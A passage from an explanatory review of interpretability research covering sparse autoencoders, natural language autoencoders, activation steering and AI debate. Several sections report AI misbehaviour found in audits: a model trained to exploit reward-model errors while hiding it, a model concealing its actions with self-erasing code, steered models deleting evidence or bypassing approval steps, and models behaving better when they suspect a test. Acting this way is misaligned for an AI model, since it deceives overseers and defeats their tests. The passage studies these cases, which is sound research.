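| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 0.69 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 | 0.66 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 0.65 | $11.02 | 10 hours |
| BERTopic | 1 | 0.62 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |

Over three datasets, 45 of 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs passed, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for the other methods. Its lead in AUC is much smaller, so its main advantage is breadth, which is what someone looking for new ideas wants. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC predicted ratings slightly better, but partly with hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as disappointment with the overall experience.

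The findings also added to earlier work. A previous study of the same headlines, which also used a language model, had produced five hypotheses that reached an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 new ones raised it to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant. In the congressional speeches, an older study had found that the phrase "oil companies" was associated with Democrats. HypotheSAEs produced a more informative description, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

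Movva and colleagues also proved a bound on how much a feature's predictive power can shrink when a label replaces it. Let *S* be the gap in the average outcome (on a scale from 0 to 1) between texts with a property and texts without it. Then:

*S*(label) ≥ *S*(feature) − δ

δ = (1 − *a*) / *q*

Here *a* is how often the label fits when the feature is active or how often the feature is active when the label fits, whichever is lower, and *q* is the share of texts the label doesn't fit or the share where the feature is inactive, whichever is smaller. If a feature has a gap of 0.30, *a* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.95, then δ is about 0.105 and the label's gap must be at least about 0.195. Most of the gaps in the headline study were between 0.1 and 0.16, so even a label this accurate would have guaranteed very little there, and the real assurance comes from the test on fresh data.

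That test also has limits. A language model did the labelling, and the regression cannot show that surprise itself causes clicks, because surprising headlines may differ from others in other ways. The same people designed the method and ran the comparison, although they gave each rival method up to 50 times the budget of their own. Other researchers have since built on the procedure. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the second step so that feature selection accounts for other variables the researcher names. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) pairs hypotheses from SAEs with statistical testing on a similarly large scale.

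### Searching a model's data and its answers

HypotheSAEs needs an outcome to predict, but *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) applies SAEs to text without one. Its co-authors include Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who had worked on the DeepMind post that deprioritised SAE research. The team fed each document to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a ready-made SAE of 65,536 features, and recorded the highest value each feature reached in the document. These values form a long checklist of the concepts in the document. The documents can come from any source, including models whose activations only the developer can see.

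Comparing the checklists for two collections shows how the collections differ. On 1,000 chat prompts, this method identified Grok-4's habit of clarifying ambiguous questions, which Grok-4 did about 20 percentage points more often than any of nine other leading models. A second language model checked each proposed difference by reading the answers. On average, the SAE proposed larger differences than language models did after reading pairs of answers, and using the language models cost two to eight times as much.

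The checklists can also show which concepts appear together unexpectedly. Jiang and colleagues planted 10 odd texts, such as Croatian passages full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the planted patterns. A language model that read the whole collection found them only for some orderings of the texts.

Jiang and colleagues then tried the method on real training data. In a sample of 10,000 examples from the set used to train the Tulu-3 model, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answers, because answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language model they used for comparison had missed this. They followed up the SAE's lead with an ordinary behavioural experiment, using new prompts, and found that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase. It sometimes did so even in answers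 to coding questions, if they had several parts and featured a character.

SAEs can be used to search for documents by property, while ordinary embeddings tend to match by topic. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the embeddings returned a document about loops, and the SAE returned one that was stuck in a loop. The SAE method costs more than embeddings, though, and its features depend on the SAE's training data. In a test of this kind of search, it worked best on text resembling that data.

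### SAEs in model audits

Auditors look for dangerous tendencies in a model, ideally before release. They often do not know what they are looking for, so if the distinction between known and unknown concepts is right, SAEs should be useful for audits.

Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive as a test case. Its training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 errors that reward models (the systems that score answers during training) supposedly all make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor must discover that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models, not just notice that it adds chocolate to recipes.

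Marks pointed out that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs in this game, and a later experiment helps explain why. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that AI agents playing the auditor could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with an SAE whose training data lacked the documents about the Oxford study. The successful SAE may have worked as a complicated way of searching for those documents. If so, it would be least useful when auditors need it most, because the data behind a real problem may be rare, or no particular documents may be responsible.

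Anthropic has nonetheless used SAEs on its own new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's capabilities and safety published with its release in February, lists SAE features among the "practical tools for investigating model behavior". In one test, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A chart of how features influenced one another linked the answer to an "ends in 91" feature, which was already active while the model read the question. This supported the view that the model had worked out the sum in advance and trusted its own result over the tool's.

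SAEs had a larger part in the April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts* (Peiris, 2026) tabulates the methods Anthropic reported using for each kind of misbehaviour. In two episodes the model hid what it had done, once with self-erasing code and once by widening a confidence interval to look less suspicious. Anthropic analysed both with SAE features for concepts such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and with a method that describes activations in words.

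For some other episodes, Anthropic used "emotion vectors", directions that researchers derived from stories about 171 chosen emotions. Peiris points out that such vectors cannot show anything outside the chosen list, and suggests running them on the concealment episodes to see whether they stay flat while the SAE features are active. An SAE's dictionary isn't built from such a list, which is a reason to use one alongside probes for known concepts. The auditors in these case studies found SAE features worth consulting, but without a control group, we can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusions without them.

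### A rival that answers in sentences

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in words and then rebuilds it from the description, gives auditors a paragraph to read in place of a list of features. Its two halves, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, are both copies of the model under study. For an activation *h* and a description *t* of up to about 500 tokens, training reduces the error:

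‖*h* − *R*(*t*)‖²

Here *R*(*t*) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. Both first train on summaries written by another Claude model, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. The finished NLAs recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

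The method has led to at least one discovery that researchers could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. When it answered one user in Russian, the descriptions of its activations contained references to Russian long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers guessed that the training data contained translated questions paired with untranslated answers, and then found such data.

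Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares NLAs with SAEs in the hidden-motive game, with both trained on general text that did not include the fictional study. It reports that auditing agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the model's training data, while agents without one won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for errors in reward models, and it did not reliably help in any version of the test.

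This result counts against the simple claim that SAEs are good at discovering unknown concepts. An SAE can only find concepts that are in its dictionary, and a concept that is rare in its training text is unlikely to be there. The NLA had an advantage because it began as a copy of the model under audit and inherited traces of the fictional study, but a real auditor with access to the model would have that advantage too. The researchers also revised the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued. Even so, the agents with an NLA failed at least 85 percent of the time. When the agents could search only the early training text, which contained the fictional documents, search alone did well and the NLA added nothing.

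The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions contain made-up claims. A description of a passage about Korean history may mention a book that the passage never names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at neighbouring positions. They could check these claims against the text, but they could not check what the descriptions implied about the model's reasoning.

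A good reconstruction does not prove that a description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that, in an artificial setting where the truth was known, verbalisers and reconstructors trained together developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor still relied on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar problem in work by Chalnev. Descriptions from a related method identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet linear probes classified the same activations better.

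An SAE feature can have a misleading label too, but the calculation behind it is simple and leaves less room for invention. SAEs also take far less compute to run. Using an NLA on every position of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about five million tokens, while an SAE needs little more than one matrix multiplication per position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs too compute-intensive to run on every token while a model trains, and think SAEs or linear probes might be practical for this. They also used SAE features to check the NLA's descriptions and found strong agreement.

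NLAs have nevertheless become a regular tool. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes them as common in pre-release audits and mentions their use during the training of Claude Opus 4.8. Auditors may not need a new NLA for every version of a model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers unchanged to retrained copies of the models they were built for. Each copy had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the verbalisers' descriptions contained the word at 14 to 27 percent of positions.

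### When a language model can just read the text

Tools that look inside a model should also be compared with a capable reader who sees only the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a writer's age group, historical period or native language. It almost always did better reading an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than reading the writing itself, so the NLA brought out knowledge that the model could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the writing, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. Auditors with access to a stronger model might therefore learn little more from the smaller one's activations.

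This matters less when the answer is not in the text. A model may suspect that it is being tested, or know why it behaves oddly, and never write it down. The evidence on such questions favours NLAs over SAEs so far, although most of it comes from the company that developed NLAs. However, Bazzani and Mossing found that their improved NLAs were no better than the original at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

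SAEs are still a cheaper way to analyse large collections of text. HypoGeniC and NLParam run a language model on every training example for every hypothesis. HypotheSAEs computes all the features of a text at once, and needs the language model only to name the chosen features and check them. Movva and colleagues estimated that running either of the other methods on 200,000 restaurant reviews would cost more than $500 and take 78 hours, against about $1 and 20 minutes for HypotheSAEs. For a few hundred documents the savings are small, and an analyst may as well give them all to a good language model.

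The quality comparisons are less reliable because they mainly used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well behind the best language models. A stronger model would probably propose better hypotheses, but it would also write better labels for SAE features, so it is unclear which method would gain more.

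## When is activation steering worth using if prompting often works better?

Activation steering is worth using when a prompt cannot produce the change a researcher wants, or produces only part of it. For getting a model to write about a given subject, a good prompt usually works better and does less harm, as a benchmark from early 2025 showed. Later work has greatly improved steering but has not removed its side effects.

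### What steering does to a model

The effect of adding α*v* to an activation *x* depends on the direction *v* and the strength α. The most common way to find a direction is to collect examples with a concept and examples without it, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

*v* = mean(*x* with the concept) − mean(*x* without it)

In the earlier three-neuron example, texts about cats averaged (0.8, 0, 0.35). If other texts average (0.3, 0.1, 0.15), the steering direction is the difference, (0.5, −0.1, 0.2). A sentence about the weather has activations (0.2, 0.6, 0.1). Steering at strength 1 changes them to (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), which partly resemble those of a text about cats but keep most of the second neuron's high value, which marked the weather. Steering at strength 10 changes them to (5.2, −0.4, 2.1), which removes the weather signal and gives the later layers much larger values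 than they received in training. The model's answers then drift away from the question and eventually become garbled.

The direction also captures any other difference between the two sets of examples. If the texts about cats came mostly from chatty forums, steering will make the model chattier too.

An SAE supplies ready-made directions in the columns of its decoder, and a researcher can simply add one to the activations. Another option is to clamp the feature, which means setting its value *z* to a chosen number α, decoding again, and adding back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The other features then cancel out, and the new activation is:

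*x* + (α − *z*)*d*

Here *d* is the feature's column. Clamping is therefore ordinary steering with its strength adjusted for how active the feature already was. Either way, the researcher has to know what the feature does.

### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and finetuning on 500 concepts taken from published labels of SAE features. It tested the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, at two layers each. Each concept had 144 training examples. In half, GPT-4o-mini had worked the concept into a response, and the other half were ordinary responses from the model under test.

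In the steering test, each method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to everyday instructions. The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one on five instructions and scored it on five others. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. A judge, also a language model, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), for relevance to the instruction (*r*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

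score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f*)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. An answer with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every line but ignores the question therefore scores 0.

In the detection test, the methods had to pick out passages that expressed the concept. Some of the other passages were decoys that used a related word in a different sense. The table gives averages over the four layers.

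| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full finetuning | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen on labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

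Full finetuning retrains all of a model's weights, and Wu and colleagues could run it only for the smaller model and 20 concepts. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and LoReFT trains a small change to the activations. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one direction to detect a concept and steer the model at the same time.

Prompting scored highest on the steering test, and its lead was wider on the larger of the two Gemma models. It scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference in means scored about 0.24 on both. SAE features scored lower than difference in means, which requires computing only two averages.

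Methods that were good at detecting concepts were not necessarily good at steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but nearly the worst at steering, presumably because a direction that separates texts about cats need not be one the model uses when it writes about cats. Choosing SAE features using labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Much of their weakness as detectors therefore came from bad feature labels.

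AxBench tested a task that suits prompting, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. Its judge rewarded the presence of a concept, so the scores do not measure how well a method suppresses one. It did not include users who try to talk the model out of its instructions, or test prompting and steering together. It measured damage only through relevance and fluency, in answers of at most 128 tokens. AxBench also acknowledges that the automatic labels for its 500 concepts lean towards individual words and miss more abstract ideas, which explains at least part of the SAEs' poor results.

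### Did AxBench undersell SAE features?

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that researchers had been steering with the wrong features because they chose them by their labels. What activated a feature was a poor predictor of how well it would steer. For example, a feature that responds to baseball may do little to make a model write about baseball. Arad and colleagues instead scored features by their influence on the model's output, and reported that this closed most of the gap between SAEs and the methods that had beaten them.

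A year later, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) tested better labels for SAE features. The labels came from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with words such as "baseball". For each feature, Jørgensen and Hansen measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and found the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags and features with little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches. Then they clamped each feature at 20 strengths and scored the answers with AxBench's judge.

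According to posts on several forums, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score in AxBench. This is a large improvement, since LoRA had scored about 0.6 on the larger Gemma and SAE features below 0.2. But LoRA was the weakest of the finetuning methods, and prompting remained better. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, so some of the gain came from easier concepts. And because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that a good one exists for any particular concept.

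The two replies agree that AxBench's labels limited SAEs' performance, but they disagree about how to fix this. Jørgensen and Hansen borrowed a test of influence on the output from Arad and colleagues, and performance fell only modestly when they left it out. If that result holds elsewhere, good labels matter more for performance than this test.

Finding the right feature is still laborious. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour are not the best ones for steering towards it. Each feature also needs its own steering strength. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the position of a feature's direction among its neighbours in the dictionary partly predicts this strength. The rank correlation was at most about 0.55 and the signal weakened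 in deeper layers, so the prediction can narrow the search for the right strength but cannot replace it.

Jørgensen and Hansen call SAE steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and do not recommend it for products. They value it in research as a way to check feature labels. If clamping the "baseball" feature makes a model write about baseball, the label describes something the model uses, not a coincidence in the texts someone happened to read. Prompting can't test this because it doesn't act on the feature.

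### Learning from what a prompt does

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) asked why prompts work so well. They had a model write an answer under a steering prompt, ran the same answer through the model without the prompt, and subtracted the two sets of activations to measure the prompt's effect at each token. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every token.

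They therefore let the strength vary with the activation itself:

*x* + α · max(0, *w*·*x* + *b*) · *v*

The weights *w* and the offset *b* set how much steering each token gets, and training adjusts them together with *v* until the steered activations resemble those under a successful prompt. In AxBench, a version that does this at every layer scored 1.120 on the larger Gemma model, compared with 1.075 for prompting. On the smaller model it scored 0.871, compared with 0.731 for prompting, but the better concept scores came with a noticeable drop in relevance.

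Steering's advantage did not hold for instructions about format, such as how many sections an answer should have. Heyman and Vandeputte tested these on four models. On Gemma 2 9B, the prompted model followed 85.7 percent of the instructions and the best steering method 71.9 percent. Steering also did worse than prompting on Phi-3 mini but better on the other two models. One likely reason for the worse results is that an instruction like "include two sections" contains a number, which a single direction per instruction cannot represent.

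Steering and prompting together did better than prompting alone on all four models. The best combination raised accuracy from 85.7 to 93.1 percent on Gemma 2 9B and from 72.5 to 89.8 percent on Phi-3 mini, though answers became less coherent on some models. For someone who can edit the activations, this may be the most useful finding among the replies to AxBench, which had only compared the two methods against each other.

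### Side effects

AxBench's score would not reveal that a steered model can no longer do arithmetic if its output stays fluent and relevant. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a broader test suite. It covers 23 methods, of which 19 act on activations and the rest are prompting and finetuning baselines. The suite measures whether the concept is present, as well as knowledge, mathematics, reading, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks.

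Yang and colleagues plotted each method's concept score against the average of eleven kinds of damage, at every strength. Heyman and Vandeputte's method still expressed concepts more strongly than prompting, but no activation method did so without causing more damage on either size of Gemma 2. In one comparison on the smaller model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11, on scales from 0 to 2. Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48.

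The damage tended to grow when the researchers changed the language of the instructions. Difference in means, for example, introduced the concept about as well in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but it reduced fluency more than twice as much.

The average gives all eleven kinds of damage equal weight, and the ranking of methods changes from one kind to another. A user who cares about only one kind might prefer steering. Yang and colleagues also see steering as useful because users can adjust its strength to produce stronger effects than a prompt can. But all their results come from two small models released in 2024. Prompting improved far more than steering when Wu and colleagues moved from the smaller Gemma to the larger one, so steering may compare even worse on today's more capable models.

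One way to reduce the damage is to stop steering early. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next few. On four open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, this often kept much of the control that constant steering gives and preserved more of the model's general ability. Early steering changes the first words, and the model continues from them. In one example, steering a single token led the model to begin with "Sorry" and refuse a request for drug synthesis instructions. The effect can also appear much later, in the format of a final answer after long reasoning.

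Zhu and Zhu's comparison with prompting suggests, from only five tasks, that steering is most useful against something a model already tends to do. Prompts did well at changing sentiment and politeness, and at making models put a mathematical answer in a box. Steering did better at making models refuse harmful requests and at making them give an answer *without* the box. Models often box their answers by habit, so only the instruction to leave out the box goes against what they already do.

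### Tests that the model recognises

Steering can be useful against evaluation awareness. Developers test models for dangerous behaviour in invented scenarios, and recent models often notice that the scenarios are invented. If a model behaves well because it has noticed, the test overstates how well it will behave in use. Prompting works poorly here, because telling a model that it is not being tested gives it a new reason to suspect that it is. Steering can weaken the suspicion without mentioning it.

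Anthropic used activation steering when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. The tests included 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model never misbehaved, and in more than 80 percent of cases it remarked that it seemed to be in a test.

They then steered against 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The researchers had found four of these by using an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final one and identify features that had grown more active on such tests during training. The other four directions came from pairs of short prompts, one describing a test or a fiction and the other an ordinary or real situation.

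Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. With some, it also began to misbehave, in 8 to 9 percent of scenarios at worst and in 5 percent or fewer with most. As a control, the researchers steered against ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests by less and never caused misbehaviour, so disturbing the model's activations does not by itself explain the misbehaviour.

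The effect of steering varied with the scenario. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in a set about financial crimes. When the steered model misbehaved, it mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful aims of its own. Even at its worst, it misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which without steering misbehaved about 11 percent of the time in the main set and over 40 percent of the time in the sabotage scenarios. This comparison is conservative because steering handicapped only the newer model.

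One transcript shows why the results are hard to interpret. In the scenario, the assistant learns that a compliance scan is about to expose its leaks of company material, and that it could delete the files unnoticed. The unsteered model refused without mentioning a test. The steered model deleted the files without any of the reasoning that usually precedes such an act. Anthropic suggested that the steered model might have started taking every action the scenario offered, or that steering might have impaired its reasoning. If steering did impair its reasoning, the transcript shows how a damaged model behaves, which is not what the testers wanted to know.

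The researchers also checked 1,000 unsteered answers from an earlier version of the model to see whether the SAE features were more active when it behaved well. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted good behaviour slightly better than chance. This weakly supports the idea that unspoken suspicion of a test improves behaviour.

### Which steered model behaves like the deployed one?

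Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a more careful version of the experiment, run on Mythos 5. The experiment used 200 scenarios, many of which had made the model remark on tests, and a steering strength low enough that the text did not visibly deteriorate. The steering directions were three related to evaluation awareness and five controls derived from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

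One of the three directions, which came from descriptions of agents who behave differently when nobody is watching, clearly reduced mentions of tests and increased misbehaviour. Mythos 5 became more willing to accept permission it could not verify and to bypass approval steps. The other two directions had smaller and less consistent effects. But some control directions increased misbehaviour by a comparable amount, which the random features had not done for Sonnet 4.5, so part of the increase may come from steering itself.

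The directions may also capture more than the intended concept. Aranguri and Bloom, whose work Anthropic cites, found that steering a model along the direction from a test to a conversation may make it friendlier, and Anthropic's own researchers found signs of the same effect. A friendlier model might comply with a bad request whether or not it suspected a test.

Similar problems appear outside Anthropic. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) tested steering against evaluation awareness on 176 harmful tasks for AI agents. Steering reduced remarks about being tested from 14 to 11 percent and refusals from 31 to 23 percent. Refusals might have fallen because the model took the tasks to be real, or because the steering direction also contained some willingness to comply. Changing selected neurons instead reduced the remarks far more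 with a similar drop in refusals, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

Steering can also fail to find an effect. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a steering method from Hua and colleagues to check whether models were hiding a preference for their own survival during tests. Suppressing evaluation awareness did not raise the self-preservation score of either model. Increasing awareness lowered the score of one model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, from 56.7 to 39.9 percent. So awareness could have hidden the preference, but the model had shown almost no awareness without steering. Only 0.8 percent of its answers contained words that indicated it.

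Testers also cannot assume that a model will not notice steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven open models to report when they were being steered, and they recognised up to 95.5 percent of interventions with concepts not used in that training, with no false alarms on clean inputs. The training did not make them better at resisting steering, and on one set of factual questions it made them easier to steer. The result shows that models can learn to detect steering, but not how much they notice without such training.

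To find out which steered version is the most realistic, researchers would have to compare each one with the model's behaviour in equally serious real situations. Anthropic says it has no reliable source of transcripts from such situations. It also cannot be sure what to steer against, because its three measures of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 agreed only weakly. A model might suspect a test even in a genuine emergency, if it were strange enough, and then the unsteered version would be the realistic one.

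Until someone has such a comparison, the results are better read as a stress test than as an estimate of how often the model will misbehave after release. Developers can take some reassurance if the model's behaviour hardly changes under many directions, and they have a reason to investigate if it misbehaves under a direction whose matched controls have no effect. The highest rate of misbehaviour among 14 directions is not an upper limit, because another direction might produce a higher one.

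### Steering in a released product

In June 2026 Anthropic planned to use steering on its own customers. The original system card for Claude Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), announced a safeguard against people who use Claude to develop competing frontier models, covering requests about, for example, pretraining pipelines or AI chip design. Fable 5's other new safeguards visibly switch the user to an older model, but this one would make the answers less effective without the user knowing. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, by the blogger mkotlikov, lists prompt changes, steering vectors and a light form of finetuning as the methods named in the card. Anthropic expected the safeguard to have little effect on the model's other behavior, according to a passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*.

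The Understanding AI article *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile". Two days after the first version, Anthropic revised the card. Requests of this kind now go to an Opus model instead, and users can see the switch. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict such use but made a serious mistake in hiding the restriction.

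Critics objected to the secrecy and to the withholding of abilities from AI researchers, and neither objection concerns how well steering works. Steering was also only one of three possible means, so the episode is little evidence about its performance. Steering can change a model without leaving a trace in the conversation, which is an advantage in a test but a fault in a product, because paying customers want to know when someone has changed the model.

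### Did researchers abandon steering?

Researchers have not abandoned activation steering. Eight of the 19 activation methods that Yang and colleagues tested come from papers published in 2026. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies the probing and steering method to six open models, and Anthropic was still using steering in its pre-release tests nine months after the Sonnet 4.5 system card. Effort has not fallen below what the remaining uses warrant, so steering does not meet the second condition for premature abandonment.

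There is good evidence that activation steering is not a general substitute for prompting and finetuning. Heyman and Vandeputte reversed the ranking on AxBench, but Yang and colleagues then showed that the extra control has drawbacks. Prompting is the better choice for something like making a chatbot more polite.

The argument that researchers overcorrected is stronger for steering with SAE features. Poor steering results contributed to Smith and colleagues' loss of confidence in SAEs, and the two replies on labels and feature selection suggest that those results made SAEs look worse than they are. But Smith and colleagues were looking for something that SAEs made newly possible, and matching the weakest finetuning baseline on concepts chosen because the features fit them would not have met that standard.

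## What can debate between AI systems still do for human judges?

Debate between AI systems has helped people judge claims outside their expertise, and an AI critic can help a weaker AI judge reject wrong answers. In experiments these gains are moderate and depend on how much more the debaters know than the judge. The original, much larger hope was that debate would let people supervise systems far more capable than themselves. That hope ran into a theoretical problem in 2020 that researchers have only partly solved.

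### How a short debate could settle a long argument

In the 2018 proposal's holiday example, the judge only had to follow one disputed point about a passport. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function gives a wrong result for a certain input, and the first system defends the function by tracing through it. The reviewer then disputes one step, which relies on an outside library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program uses a different version of the library. A person can settle the dispute by checking the version, without having read the program.

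Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved a theorem about such games. *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who works in polynomial time can get right answers to any question in the class PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows only moderately with the length of the question. PSPACE contains problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an enormous amount of time. Judges could therefore check answers that they could never work out alone. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find the flaw in any false argument.

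### False arguments that nobody can refute

Beth Barnes tested debate at OpenAI with people as the debaters. Geoffrey Irving described the experiments to Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026. Two people argued about the answer to a physics problem before a judge who had not seen the problem. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to prevent them, until she found one she could not prevent. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that sounded right but was false, and neither debater knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

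Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Cleverer debaters would still face this problem, as an example from number theory shows. Suppose the debate is about whether a very large number is prime, and the number is really the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it is not prime without finding its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into 100 ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. If the honest debater challenges a claim at random, that claim will probably be true.

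Brown-Cohen and other researchers offered a first remedy in 2024. Their rules required debaters to write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge, so an honest debater could always win with a reasonable amount of computing. In the software example, however, the programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. This removed the main advantage of the original scheme, which let debaters go straight to the disputed point.

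### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, with others joining for the later version, proposed a debate game between a prover and an estimator. The prover defends an answer. The estimator only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws yes or no at random with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
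2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, about right or too high. It also splits the claim into subclaims that would together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The computer draws one combination using those probabilities and works out whether the main claim would be true in that case. This tests whether the estimator's new probabilities agree with its old one.
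5. The prover chooses one subclaim to examine further. The estimator's probability for it is now the one in dispute, and steps 2 to 4 begin again with higher stakes.
6. When the subclaims are simple enough, a person judges the one that the prover has chosen, and the computer compares this verdict with the estimator's probability.

The prover's reward in each round is:

stake × *s* × (outcome − *p*)

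Here *p* is the estimator's earlier probability, and the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The prover's bet, *s*, is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.05, but its probabilities for the subclaims together imply 0.37. If the prover bet on "too low", it gains 0.32 of the stake on average, so the estimator loses by dismissing a claim and then accepting the evidence for it.

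### A chain of 100 steps

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and its conclusion holds only if every step is right. One step is wrong, but nobody knows which. The estimator gives each step a probability of 0.99. If the steps are independent, the probability of the conclusion is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw. The prover can gain little by challenging any one step, because that step is probably right, and in that case the estimate was off by only 0.01.

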